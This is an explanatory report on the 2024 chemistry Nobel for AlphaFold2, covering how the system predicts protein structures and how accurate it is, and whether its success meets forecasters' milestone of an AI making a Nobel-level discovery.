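# AlphaFold's 2024 Nobel Prize and the question of whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery

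## The 2024 chemistry prize and the milestone it is used to test

In October 2024, half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, of the AI company Google DeepMind, for predicting the shapes of proteins. They did this with AlphaFold2, an AI system that DeepMind presented in 2020. AlphaFold2 is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its chemical parts.

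By then, people who forecast AI progress had for years been watching for an AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, an event this report calls the milestone. If AlphaFold2's predictions were worth the 2024 prize, the milestone may already have happened. Some say it plainly has. Others answer that the prize went to two men, who had taken on the problem and built a system to solve it.

### Proteins and the prediction problem

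Proteins drive the chemical reactions of living things and also serve as hormones, antibodies and the material of tissues. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biochemists call residues once they are part of the chain. Proteins generally use 20 kinds of amino acid, and a chain can have from tens to several thousand of them. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape.

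A protein's shape determines what it can do. An enzyme speeds up a reaction by holding the reacting molecules in a pocket that fits them. An antibody sticks to a virus because a patch of its surface matches a patch of the virus's. Someone who knows a protein's shape can start to work out its function, and perhaps look for a drug that blocks an enzyme's pocket. *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of the prize, mentions research on antibiotic resistance and on enzymes that can decompose plastic.

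The classic way to find a protein's shape by experiment is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays through a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how the rays scatter. This still takes a long time, as Alex Lopatka notes in Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024), and some proteins will not form crystals at all. Biologists have identified more than 200 million protein sequences, but the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, held about 200,000 structures in 2024, or roughly one for every thousand sequences. Those counts come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background that Johan Åqvist wrote for the Nobel Committee for Chemistry.

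Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 chemistry prize, gave the reason to think that a protein's shape could be computed from its sequence without an experiment. He found that after a protein unfolds reversibly, it folds back into the same shape. The order of its amino acids must therefore contain nearly all the information that fixes the shape.

A protein's sequence determines its structure, but the structure is hard to find. Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a chain could in theory take, and scientists often give the figure as about 10^47 for a chain of 100 residues. Allowing each residue three positions gives a number of that size, since 3^100 is about 5 × 10^47. A protein that tried a trillion shapes every second would need about 10^35 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Real proteins fold faster than that, a contrast known as Levinthal's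 paradox, so they cannot be searching at random. Something in the chain must bias it towards certain routes. The number of shapes also meant that nobody could predict a structure by checking every one.

Åqvist separates two easily confused problems: how a protein chain folds into its final shape, which is a large field of study in its own right, and what that shape will be. The prize for AlphaFold2 concerns the second problem.

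Researchers tried for decades to predict protein structure. In 1974 Chou and Fasman used 15 proteins of known structure to calculate how likely each amino acid was to appear in helices or sheets, the two regular patterns that stretches of a chain tend to form. They used those averages to predict the pattern along a new chain. The predictions were not very accurate, mainly because residues far apart on the chain can end up side by side once it folds, and these contacts also affect the local pattern.

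A different approach was to simulate the physics atom by atom. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated one microsecond of a 36-residue miniprotein's motion and saw it fold into something like its natural shape. By 2010 Shaw and colleagues could fold several small proteins correctly in simulations that covered milliseconds. The physics in these programs was evidently good enough, but the simulations needed so much computing that nobody could expect to fold large proteins this way any time soon.

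Progress, or the lack of it, was also easy to measure. Every two years since 1994, researchers have held CASP, a blind test in which groups predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. In 2016 the best predictions for the hardest proteins still averaged under 40 on a scale that runs to 100. AlphaFold2 reached about 90 in 2020, roughly the accuracy of an experiment. That result came 48 years after Anfinsen's prize, which is why the Academy's announcement called structure prediction a "50-year-old problem".

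### The award

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the chemistry prize on 9 October 2024. It awarded one half to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction".

Baker's half of the prize rewards work on the reverse problem, finding a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 his group published Top7, a 93-residue protein whose fold matched nothing in the PDB, and its X-ray structure agreed with the design. The Academy credited Baker, although a computer program called Rosetta did the searching.

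A day earlier, the Academy had given the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). AlphaFold2 is a kind of program that builds on their work from the 1980s onward.

Alfred Nobel's instructions partly determine what a chemistry prize can mean. *The will of Alfred Nobel from 27 November, 1895*, in the English text published by the Nobel Foundation, sets aside one fifth of the yearly interest on his fortune for "the person who made the most important chemical discovery or improvement".

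Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, thinks an AI could one day win a Nobel Prize, but legal personhood is among the obstacles he has to address in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024). The word "person" in the English translation of Nobel's will is weak grounds for excluding machines. Nobel was hardly thinking of computers when he drafted the will in 1895, and he wrote it in Swedish. A shortened Swedish version on the Nobel Prize's official website, *Testamentet faktatext* (2025), has only *den, som*, "the one who", so "person" appears to be the translator's choice.

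Nobel's will allows the chemistry prize to be given for a "discovery or improvement," so the prize is not proof of a discovery. Heiner Linke, who chaired the chemistry committee, did call both halves of the 2024 prize discoveries. Still, someone who considers AlphaFold2 a superb method rather than a discovery can consistently hold that the prize was deserved.

### Why forecasters use a Nobel-level discovery as a milestone

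The milestone goes back at least to 2016, when Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed a grand challenge for his field. *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016) called for an AI system that could make major discoveries in biomedical science worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) gave the project its name and a target date of 2050. Kitano used the prize as a "symbolic target" to indicate how big the discoveries should be, and was not much interested in the medal itself.

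Forecasters probably took to the idea because a discovery differs from most tests of AI, which are exams with set problems, known answers and a score. A system can do well on an exam because its training data contained the answers or something close to them, and even a high score earned without that help may be a poor guide to what the system can do elsewhere. With a discovery, nobody knows the result beforehand, and it has to convince experts who have no stake in the AI company.

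The standard is also high. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, told Jenna Ahart that he looks for work that is useful, has a rich impact and opens a door to further understanding (*Nature*, October 2025; republished in Scientific American as *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*). A company cannot easily stage such work for a product launch, and when it does happen, it is reported worldwide.

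The drawback is that prizes come late. The AlphaFold2 paper appeared in 2021 and the prize followed three years later, which is unusually quick for a Nobel. Forecasters who do not want to wait for a prize therefore ask about discoveries *worthy* of one. For example, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, specifies "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field". Such a question can be settled sooner, but someone has to judge which work is worthy.

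The Nobel committee gave the prize for AlphaFold2, so there is no need to argue about whether the work reaches Nobel level. It is still an open question whether an AI *made* the discovery.

Traders on the Manifold question had this difficulty even before the award. One wrote that AlphaFold would clearly settle the question as yes if it won a Nobel. Another asked why the progress on protein folding had not already counted. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* before 2030, which resolved as yes, was much easier for forecasters because it is about the creators, and the announcement names the winners.

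### The assisted and the autonomous reading

The milestone has two readings. Under the assisted reading, AI reaches it by being essential to a Nobel-level discovery, whoever directed the work. The autonomous reading requires an AI system to make the discovery with little or no human involvement.

Forecasters use both readings of the milestone, usually without saying which they mean. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that within 12 months an AI system would work with humans to make a Nobel-winning discovery, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*. This is the assisted reading, which AlphaFold2 had arguably already satisfied. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, told Ahart that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He meant models that generate their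 own questions, then design and perform their own experiments without needing a human. Clark's forecast could come true while Rodriques's was still a long way off.

Sceptics make the same slip. Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* reports that Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, doubts that AI could win one without major human help. Another scientist in the article, Hell, insists that someone will have to understand when the AI is right and confirm the finding in the lab. Both objections apply to the autonomous reading but not to the assisted one, which allows any amount of human help.

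Many levels of autonomy also lie between the assisted and autonomous readings. Rodriques describes an intermediate stage in which AI gets better at developing and evaluating its own hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. Kitano asks for research that is "highly" rather than fully autonomous. A system that chose its own hypotheses and experiments after people had told it which disease to work on would do far more than the assisted reading requires. Whether it met the autonomous one would depend on how much human involvement counts as "little".

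The dispute over AlphaFold is largely between these readings. Two people can agree on what AlphaFold2 did and what its makers did, and still disagree about whether the milestone has happened, because they mean different things by it. Åqvist uses both readings in a single sentence of his background paper for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, where he calls the design of AlphaFold2 "an ingenious piece of neural network engineering" by Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers, and adds that it can be viewed as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". Ahart separates the two more sharply, writing that the 2024 prizes were awarded for scientific advances behind AI systems, "not for ones made by AI".

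People who choose the same reading still disagree on three questions. The first is how far people chose the question, the data, the method and the test of success, and whether those choices leave AlphaFold2 with enough of the discovery to call it the AI's own. The second is whether a narrow system, built and trained for one kind of task, can meet the milestone, or whether only a general system that can take on many kinds would count. The third is what can be concluded from the names on the prize, given that a machine was not eligible to win it.

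## How AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape, and how accurate it is

How much of the discovery should be credited to AlphaFold2 depends partly on what the network does and how accurate its predictions are. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the 3D position of every atom heavier than hydrogen in a protein from its amino-acid sequence.

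### Searching for a protein's relatives

The user enters the sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Ordinary search programs then look through databases of known sequences for relatives of the protein. Most relatives are versions of the protein from other species. These versions descend from a common ancestor and have kept much the same shape, though many of their amino acids have changed. The programs line up the relatives under the user's sequence to form a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table in which each row is one sequence and each column is one position along the chain.

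Columns that change together give clues to the protein's shape. Suppose residue 12 is positively charged and sits against residue 87, which is negatively charged, so the two attract. A mutation that makes residue 12 negative would push them apart and could ruin the protein. If another mutation then makes residue 87 positive, the attraction returns. Across many species, columns 12 and 87 will tend to change together, even though the residues are 75 places apart on the chain. So when biologists see two columns change together, they can infer that the residues probably touch in the folded protein.

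Researchers had this idea in the 1990s, and CASP added a category for predicting contacts in 1996, but the predictions stayed unreliable for about twenty years. According to the scientific background from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the statistics were oversimplified. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. After researchers learned to separate direct from indirect correlations and began using machine learning, more than 45% of the predicted contacts were correct in 2016 and about 70% in 2018.

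AlphaFold2's accuracy drops substantially when the MSA has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network uses the MSA to find roughly the right shape and can then refine that shape with little further use of the MSA. They also repeated their CASP predictions without two large databases that include sequences from environmental samples such as soil. The average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100, though most scores hardly changed and a few fell by more than 20 points.

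The search programs also look for known structures of related proteins, which the network can use as templates. The network does not depend on these templates, and DeepMind trained some versions without them.

### The Evoformer

The network turns the MSA into a table of numbers and sets up a second table, the pair table, with a row and a column for every residue. For a protein of 100 residues, the pair table has 10,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing how two residues relate, and training determines what those numbers encode.

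Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of a network that DeepMind named the Evoformer. Each block uses each table to update the other. To update the pair table, the block takes each pair of columns in the MSA, multiplies their numbers together within each sequence and adds up the results over all the sequences. This calculation can pick up columns that change together. During training, the model learned which correlations to look for, without DeepMind specifying them.

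The block also has to make the distances in the pair table consistent with each other. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 11 Å from C, a rule called the triangle inequality. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The Evoformer therefore updates the cell for A and C using the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. DeepMind's researchers chose this design because the predicted structure had to fit into three dimensions.

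Information also flows from the pair table back to the MSA through an operation called attention. When a network uses attention to update one item, it calculates how much weight to give each of the others. The pair table shifts these weights, so a likely contact between two residues can affect how the network processes their columns in the MSA. The network then uses the revised MSA to update the pair table again. Earlier systems passed information from the MSA to the pairs only once, but AlphaFold2 does so in every block.

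### Building the structure

After the Evoformer, a part of the network called the structure module places the residues in space. It uses the pair table and the protein's own row of the MSA. Three backbone atoms in each residue form a rigid triangle, and the module predicts each triangle's position and orientation.

All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation. The module moves and turns them over several rounds, and for most of this time it doesn't keep them joined in a chain. Neighbouring residues can drift apart, and Jumper and colleagues call the result a "residue gas". Moving the residues separately lets the module improve every part of the structure at once. In an intact chain, turning one link would swing everything after it, so a small repair in one place could misplace a part that was already right.

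The structure module uses a form of attention that accounts for the residues' current positions in space, and its results do not depend on which way the protein faces. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program moves the atoms slightly to repair broken bonds and overlaps, but this does not make the structure measurably more accurate.

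AlphaFold2 then feeds its output back in at the start and runs the network again, which DeepMind calls recycling. In one analysis, the team followed four passes through the 48 blocks, or 192 steps, and trained extra structure modules to show what shape the network would have produced at each step. For LmrP, a protein that carries substances across a bacterial membrane, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the protein's helices and sheets many times and needed nearly all the steps to reach a good structure.

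AlphaFold2 also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely the local distances around that residue will match an experimental structure. Users generally treat scores above 90 as very high confidence. A long stretch of low scores may mean that the prediction is poor or that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

DeepMind trained five versions of the network, and AlphaFold2 keeps whichever version's prediction has the highest confidence. After the database search, one version takes about a minute on a single graphics processor to predict the shape of a protein with 384 residues, and about two hours for one with 2,500.

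### How DeepMind trained the network

DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures released in the PDB up to 30 April 2018. The network predicted a structure from a sequence and its MSA. A program measured how far the prediction was from the experimental structure, then slightly adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error. DeepMind repeated this over about 10 million samples, most of them pieces of protein 256 residues long. The main training took about a week on 128 processor cores built for machine learning, and training on longer pieces took another four days.

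Measuring the error takes some care. The program moves the predicted structure until one residue's triangle lies exactly on its true counterpart, and then measures how far every atom is from where it should be. It does this again for each of the other residues. If p(k,i) is the predicted position of atom *i* as measured from residue *k*, and t(k,i) is its true position, the error for that combination is

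min(c, |p(k,i) − t(k,i)|)

where c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. The overall error is the average over all combinations. A protein with 100 residues and 800 atoms gives 80,000 of them. Jumper and colleagues call this the frame-aligned point error. It strongly favours getting atoms right relative to their own surroundings, and it also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. A simpler measure that only compared distances between atoms could not do this, since those distances are the same in both.

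The network was trained on other tasks at the same time, including restoring MSA entries that the program had hidden or altered at random. To do this well, it had to learn how related sequences vary, including which positions vary together.

DeepMind also used some of the many proteins with a known sequence but no known structure. It had a trained network predict structures for 355,993 sequences and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the samples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. This procedure, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably. Although the new network was trained on the old one's predictions, it had to reach the same structures from less information, because DeepMind gave it cropped proteins and thinned-out MSAs.

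AlphaFold2 was trained on structures from the PDB, so it predicts the structure most likely to appear there. Its predictions sometimes reflect things that are not in the input. In one CASP protein, it correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion, although its input included no zinc and it cannot place zinc in its output.

### The redesign after AlphaFold1

DeepMind had entered CASP once before, in 2018, with a system now known as AlphaFold1. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's central part, a convolutional network. Networks of this type, then common in image recognition, pass small filters across a grid. In AlphaFold1, the grid was a table of residue pairs. For each pair, the network estimated how likely the residues were to be at various distances from each other.

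AlphaFold1's network did not produce a structure. A separate procedure turned the estimated distances into a score, which was low when a shape agreed with them, and then adjusted the angles along the chain step by step to bring the score down. It did this from many starting points and kept the shape with the lowest score. AlphaFold1 produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 protein domains in CASP13 that had no close relative of known structure to copy from, against 14 for the next best method. (A domain is a compact section of a protein that usually folds as a unit.)

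The team designed a new network for AlphaFold2, replacing convolutions with attention so that information could pass more easily between residues far apart on the chain. AlphaFold1's network had been trained to predict distances between residues. The new network produced the atomic positions itself, so training could use errors in the final structure to adjust every earlier stage, including how the network processed the MSA.

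### The blind test

CASP's rules prevent groups from tuning their methods to the answers or reporting only their successes. The organisers send out protein sequences before anyone publishes the structures, and groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

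The main measure of accuracy is the GDT score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their true position, with one particular backbone atom representing each residue. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 Å. The Prediction Center's *Results Table HELP* defines the score as the average of the four percentages.

If a prediction for a protein of 100 residues places 60 within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 92 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, its score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83. A less accurate prediction, with 15, 35, 65 and 85 residues within the same limits, scores 50. At about that level, the backbone usually has the right overall fold, but many details are wrong. A prediction with 75, 90, 96 and 99 residues within the limits scores 90. Even two experimental structures of the same protein would not agree perfectly, and the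 CASP organisers treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, AlphaFold1 raised the best average score on the hardest proteins from under 40 in 2016 to about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 raised it to about 90 in 2020. Physics Today instead gives almost 70 for 2018, and the trend line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew for 2020 falls to about 85 at its most difficult end, partly because three unusual proteins scored very low. By any of these figures, scores on the hardest proteins rose more in those four years than in the previous two decades.

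AlphaFold2's median score across all 92 CASP14 domains was 92.4, and it scored above 90 on 58 of them. Jumper and colleagues also report the errors as distances, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each case. The median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. When they counted all the atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold2 and 3.5 Å for the next best group.

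Ninety-two domains is a small sample, so the team also tested AlphaFold2 on structures added to the PDB after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains without a close match in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This error is larger than at CASP, but the test used whole chains, in which a small mistake in the angle between two domains can put many residues out of place.

AlphaFold2 had a little human help at CASP14. DeepMind entered it in the "human" category, which allows people to intervene, and a researcher checked each prediction before submission. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all the predictions were submitted without manual changes. The exceptions included an enzyme of 2,180 residues, which the network predicted as partly unfolded. The researchers predicted some sections separately and gave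 these back to the network as templates for the whole chain. They later found that training on longer pieces of protein fixed the problem. The final system scored an average of 86.5 on the enzyme's domains without intervention, slightly better than the earlier 85.4 with it.

Some of the remaining disagreements between AlphaFold2 and experiment may not have been prediction errors. For one CASP14 protein, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in seven others, the best models differed from experiment in small regions containing 105 residues, 64 of which were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Packing proteins into a crystal can bend them, so the predictions may have been closer to the shape in a living cell.

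### What "solved" leaves out

In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper, Åqvist limits the claim to monomeric proteins, which consist of a single chain. This is a considerable restriction, because most proteins work together with others. One of AlphaFold2's worst results at CASP14 was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the tail that some bacteria swim with. The structure contains 52 subunits, and part of each chain forms part of its neighbour's fold. CASP had not told the groups about this assembly, so they predicted the chain as if it were alone. AlphaFold2 is generally much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contacts with different chains.

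AlphaFold2 also tends to give one shape for proteins that have several. The transport protein LmrP opens towards the inside of the cell at some times and towards the outside at others, but AlphaFold2's first five predictions for it were nearly identical. Researchers supplied templates of the other shape, but these had little effect when the MSA contained more than 5,000 related sequences. They got the other shape only after cutting the MSA to 30 sequences.

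AlphaFold2 also does not explain how a protein folds. Its 192 intermediate structures are steps in a calculation that ends at the same shape as real folding. They look a little like a film of folding, but a real chain never starts with all its residues at one point or breaks into loose pieces along the way. The steps do not resolve Levinthal's paradox. This is true even if, as Åqvist thinks likely, the network has learned some of the physics that holds proteins together.

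### Predictions against experimental data

The strong CASP results led some people to ask whether biologists still needed experiments. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this more severely than CASP does. A crystallographer uses the scattered X-rays to calculate a map of where the electrons are. The structure in the PDB is an interpretation of that map and may contain mistakes. The researchers therefore calculated maps for 102 crystal structures without using the PDB's versions, and compared AlphaFold2's predictions directly with those maps.

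The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.86 for the PDB structures. Some of the gap came from predictions that were right in each part but slightly bent overall, or had a domain at the wrong angle. When the researchers corrected for this, the correlation rose to 0.67, still well below that of the PDB structures.

They also checked how well the confidence scores indicated the size of the errors, using the backbone positions in the PDB as the standard:

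| Confidence score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold2's confidence scores are useful, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But even where confidence was highest, 10% of residues were off by more than 2 Å. Some disagreement is normal because proteins are flexible, but when the researchers compared pairs of structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal, only 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å.

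About 7% of side chains in the moderate-to-high-confidence parts of the predictions clearly conflicted with the experimental data, compared with 2% between pairs of crystals. The predictions were no more accurate for residues that matter for a protein's function. These errors could be a serious problem for drug design, because a single misplaced side chain can change the shape of the pocket the drug has to fit.

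These results are compatible with CASP's. A GDT score of 90 means that the backbone is close to the right place nearly everywhere. The score does not measure side chains, and a residue that is 0.9 Å out counts as fully correct even at the strictest cutoff. Comparison with electron density maps is a stricter test. If anything, Terwilliger and colleagues' sample was favourable, since 86% of its residues had confidence scores above 90. Across all human proteins the figure is 36%, though many of the remaining residues probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape.

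Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment. AlphaFold2 has also made those experiments easier. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase, the relative timing of the waves, which crystallographers need to calculate a map. They can often recover the phase by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) cites many cases in which a prediction served as that starting structure, including some where every starting model from the PDB had failed.

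### AlphaFold3 and the problems that remain

In 2024 Hassabis, Jumper and their colleagues reported AlphaFold3, which, according to Physics Today, also predicts the structures of complexes containing nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), small molecules and other components. AlphaFold3 extends prediction beyond single protein chains, for which the committee considered the problem solved, and lets researchers model a protein together with a possible drug.

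CASP has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 round, CASP16, covered proteins with alternative shapes, proteins bound to small molecules, and RNA structures (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). AlphaFold2 was not built to predict small molecules or RNA, and earlier it had trouble with LmrP, a protein that takes more than one shape.

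## What the published versions of the milestone require

AlphaFold2 predicts many protein structures with close to experimental accuracy, and its makers won a Nobel Prize for it. Whether that meets the milestone depends on which of several published versions is used. They differ on how independent the AI has to be, whether it can be a specialized system, and who decides whether it has met the milestone.

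Some criteria concern an AI's abilities instead of its discoveries. Anthropic, for example, has forecast systems with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners. An AI could meet this criterion before it had discovered anything. AlphaFold2 does not meet it, since it cannot write text, but it contributed to prizewinning work.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's version is the most demanding. In 2021 he asked researchers to build AI Scientists, systems that would do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050.

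Kitano set two goals. An AI Scientist must do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. It must also choose its research topics strategically and explain its results in publications, including the reasoning behind a discovery, its applications and its consequences for society. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries, so one would not be enough.

Kitano wants a flow of discoveries because he thinks of discovery as a search. One of his examples is Shinya Yamanaka, a winner of the 2012 medicine prize, who found a way to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells. With that goal in mind, Yamanaka searched biological data for candidate proteins, then experimented until he found four that worked. Human scientists can test only a few hypotheses, so they pick the ones most likely to matter. An AI Scientist would test as many as it could, including ones that seem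 unimportant, because the importance of a finding sometimes becomes clear only after several more findings. Kitano concedes that science is harder to search than a board game such as Go. The number of possible hypotheses is unlimited, published data contain errors, and testing a hypothesis often takes an experiment.

Kitano chose the word "autonomously" deliberately. He also proposed the challenge to the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme, and in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues, he explains that the word makes the target harder. Without it, "a system for data analysis or precise machine learning" might be enough to meet the target, and someone unimpressed by AlphaFold2 could describe it that way.

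The 2021 paper describes several stages toward autonomy. At first, scientists use AI as a tool for isolated tasks, such as classifying images, and give it full instructions. Later systems carry out complex tasks that people define in advance. At the semi-autonomous stage, people decide what to investigate and the AI works out how. At the final stage, the AI also decides what to investigate next.

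Kitano applies this scale strictly, as his classification of a robot called Adam shows. Ross King, now at the University of Cambridge and an organiser of the challenge, built Adam with colleagues to study yeast. By 2009 Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism, run experiments to test them and confirmed some new findings, which King's team then checked by hand. Kitano still classes Adam as automated rather than autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. AlphaFold2 covers less of the research process than Adam did, since it runs no experiments.

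Kitano's version of the milestone allows human involvement. He doubts that a system can be fully autonomous, because its owner's intentions will always influence what it does, and he expects human experts to work alongside it or monitor it. In Scientific American, Ahart describes the challenge as calling for a breakthrough "without human intervention", which is stricter than Kitano's text.

Kitano also proposed a variant in which nobody notices that the winner is an AI. In the Moonshot document, he uses the name Nobel Turing Challenge only for this variant and calls it the highest level of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. The 2021 paper describes how a developer could invent a scientist, obtain an ORCID iD (an identifier that researchers attach to their publications) and have the AI write the papers. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous author of the bitcoin paper,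 showed that people will take work seriously without meeting its author. Kitano would consider the challenge "practically achieved" once someone had to alert the Nobel committee to possible confusion about who the recipients were. There was no such confusion in 2024, when it was well known who had built AlphaFold2.

Neither Kitano nor King appears to have said whether AlphaFold2 meets the challenge. Kitano's 2021 paper, published after CASP14 but three years before the prize, mentions AlphaFold once, in a passage on drug discovery, as an example of AI's effect on biomedical research. In King's March 2026 interview with AIhub, *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science*, the interviewer mentioned AlphaFold's share of the prize in her first question, but King talked about Adam instead. He later described the challenge as a goal for 2050 and said that AI was not yet close to generating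 research questions and directing the course of research, so he evidently regards the challenge as still open.

King also said that most of the systems in his field don't do hypothesis-driven science. They optimise something, such as a battery material, which he considers useful "but not necessarily science". He did not say whether AlphaFold2 belongs in that group. He is also unsure whether an AI Scientist would need to be general. When his interviewer suggested that it would have to understand more than its own subject, King replied that people once thought the same about chess, and that human intuition is a poor guide here.

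### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, less than three months after the chemistry prize, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which set out the terms of a bet between them. Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expects rapid progress. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

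The ninth task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with "little or no human involvement". This is the autonomous reading, and it sets a higher bar for significance than the Nobel Prize does. Nobel's will allows a prize for an improvement, and a discovery can deserve a prize without changing how a whole field thinks. AlphaFold2 transformed what structural biologists can do, but it answered a question they had been asking for 50 years, so it is debatable whether it amounts to a new paradigm.

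Since the two men signed these terms after the prize, they presumably did not think AlphaFold2 had already completed the ninth task. This is weak evidence, though, because they took the tasks from essays Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024 and may not have reconsidered each one after the prize.

Marcus and Brundage also limit how specialised the AI can be. They meant the ten tasks as a test of general intelligence, so ten completely separate systems would not qualify. People may adapt a system to a task, much as a human screenwriter first watches some films and practises, but they may not build "a completely bespoke system designed for a single task". Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget for each task of about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort. DeepMind's researchers had two years between the CASP rounds of AlphaFold1 and AlphaFold2, so even one person working throughout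 that period would have far exceeded the limit on effort.

A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and months to consult experts if necessary. The panel is to judge whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, because Marcus and Brundage do not want a task to fail merely because nobody tried it, for example because it had no commercial value. This rule makes sense for writing obituaries but is odd for Nobel-calibre discoveries. It seems to let the judges decide that an AI *could* make such a discovery before any AI had, and I find it hard to see how they would know.

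The outcome of the bet may also be a poor measure of the milestone. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI fails at all three, Brundage loses even if it completes the other seven. But he wins if it fails only at the discoveries. The panel's decision on the ninth task, which covers discoveries, is more relevant to the milestone than who wins.

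Brundage offered odds of 10 to 1, which would make financial sense only if he put his chance of winning above about 91%. When 54 people had answered Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave him a 17% chance. Related Metaculus questions stood at 99% for AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and 90% for AI converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, so the forecasters probably doubted the 2027 deadline and the three prize-level tasks rather than AI progress in general.

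### Questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus forecasters had two questions about AI and the Nobel Prize, and the 2024 award settled only one. The question of whether AlphaFold's creators would win before 2030 resolved as yes. It set no condition on what the AI did, so a prize for building the tool was enough.

The other question is Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). It stayed open after the award, as its title would suggest, because the winners were Hassabis and Jumper. The forecasts moved a good deal during 2025:

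| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 67 | 69 |
| A quarter of the probability falls before | April 2031 | November 2029 |
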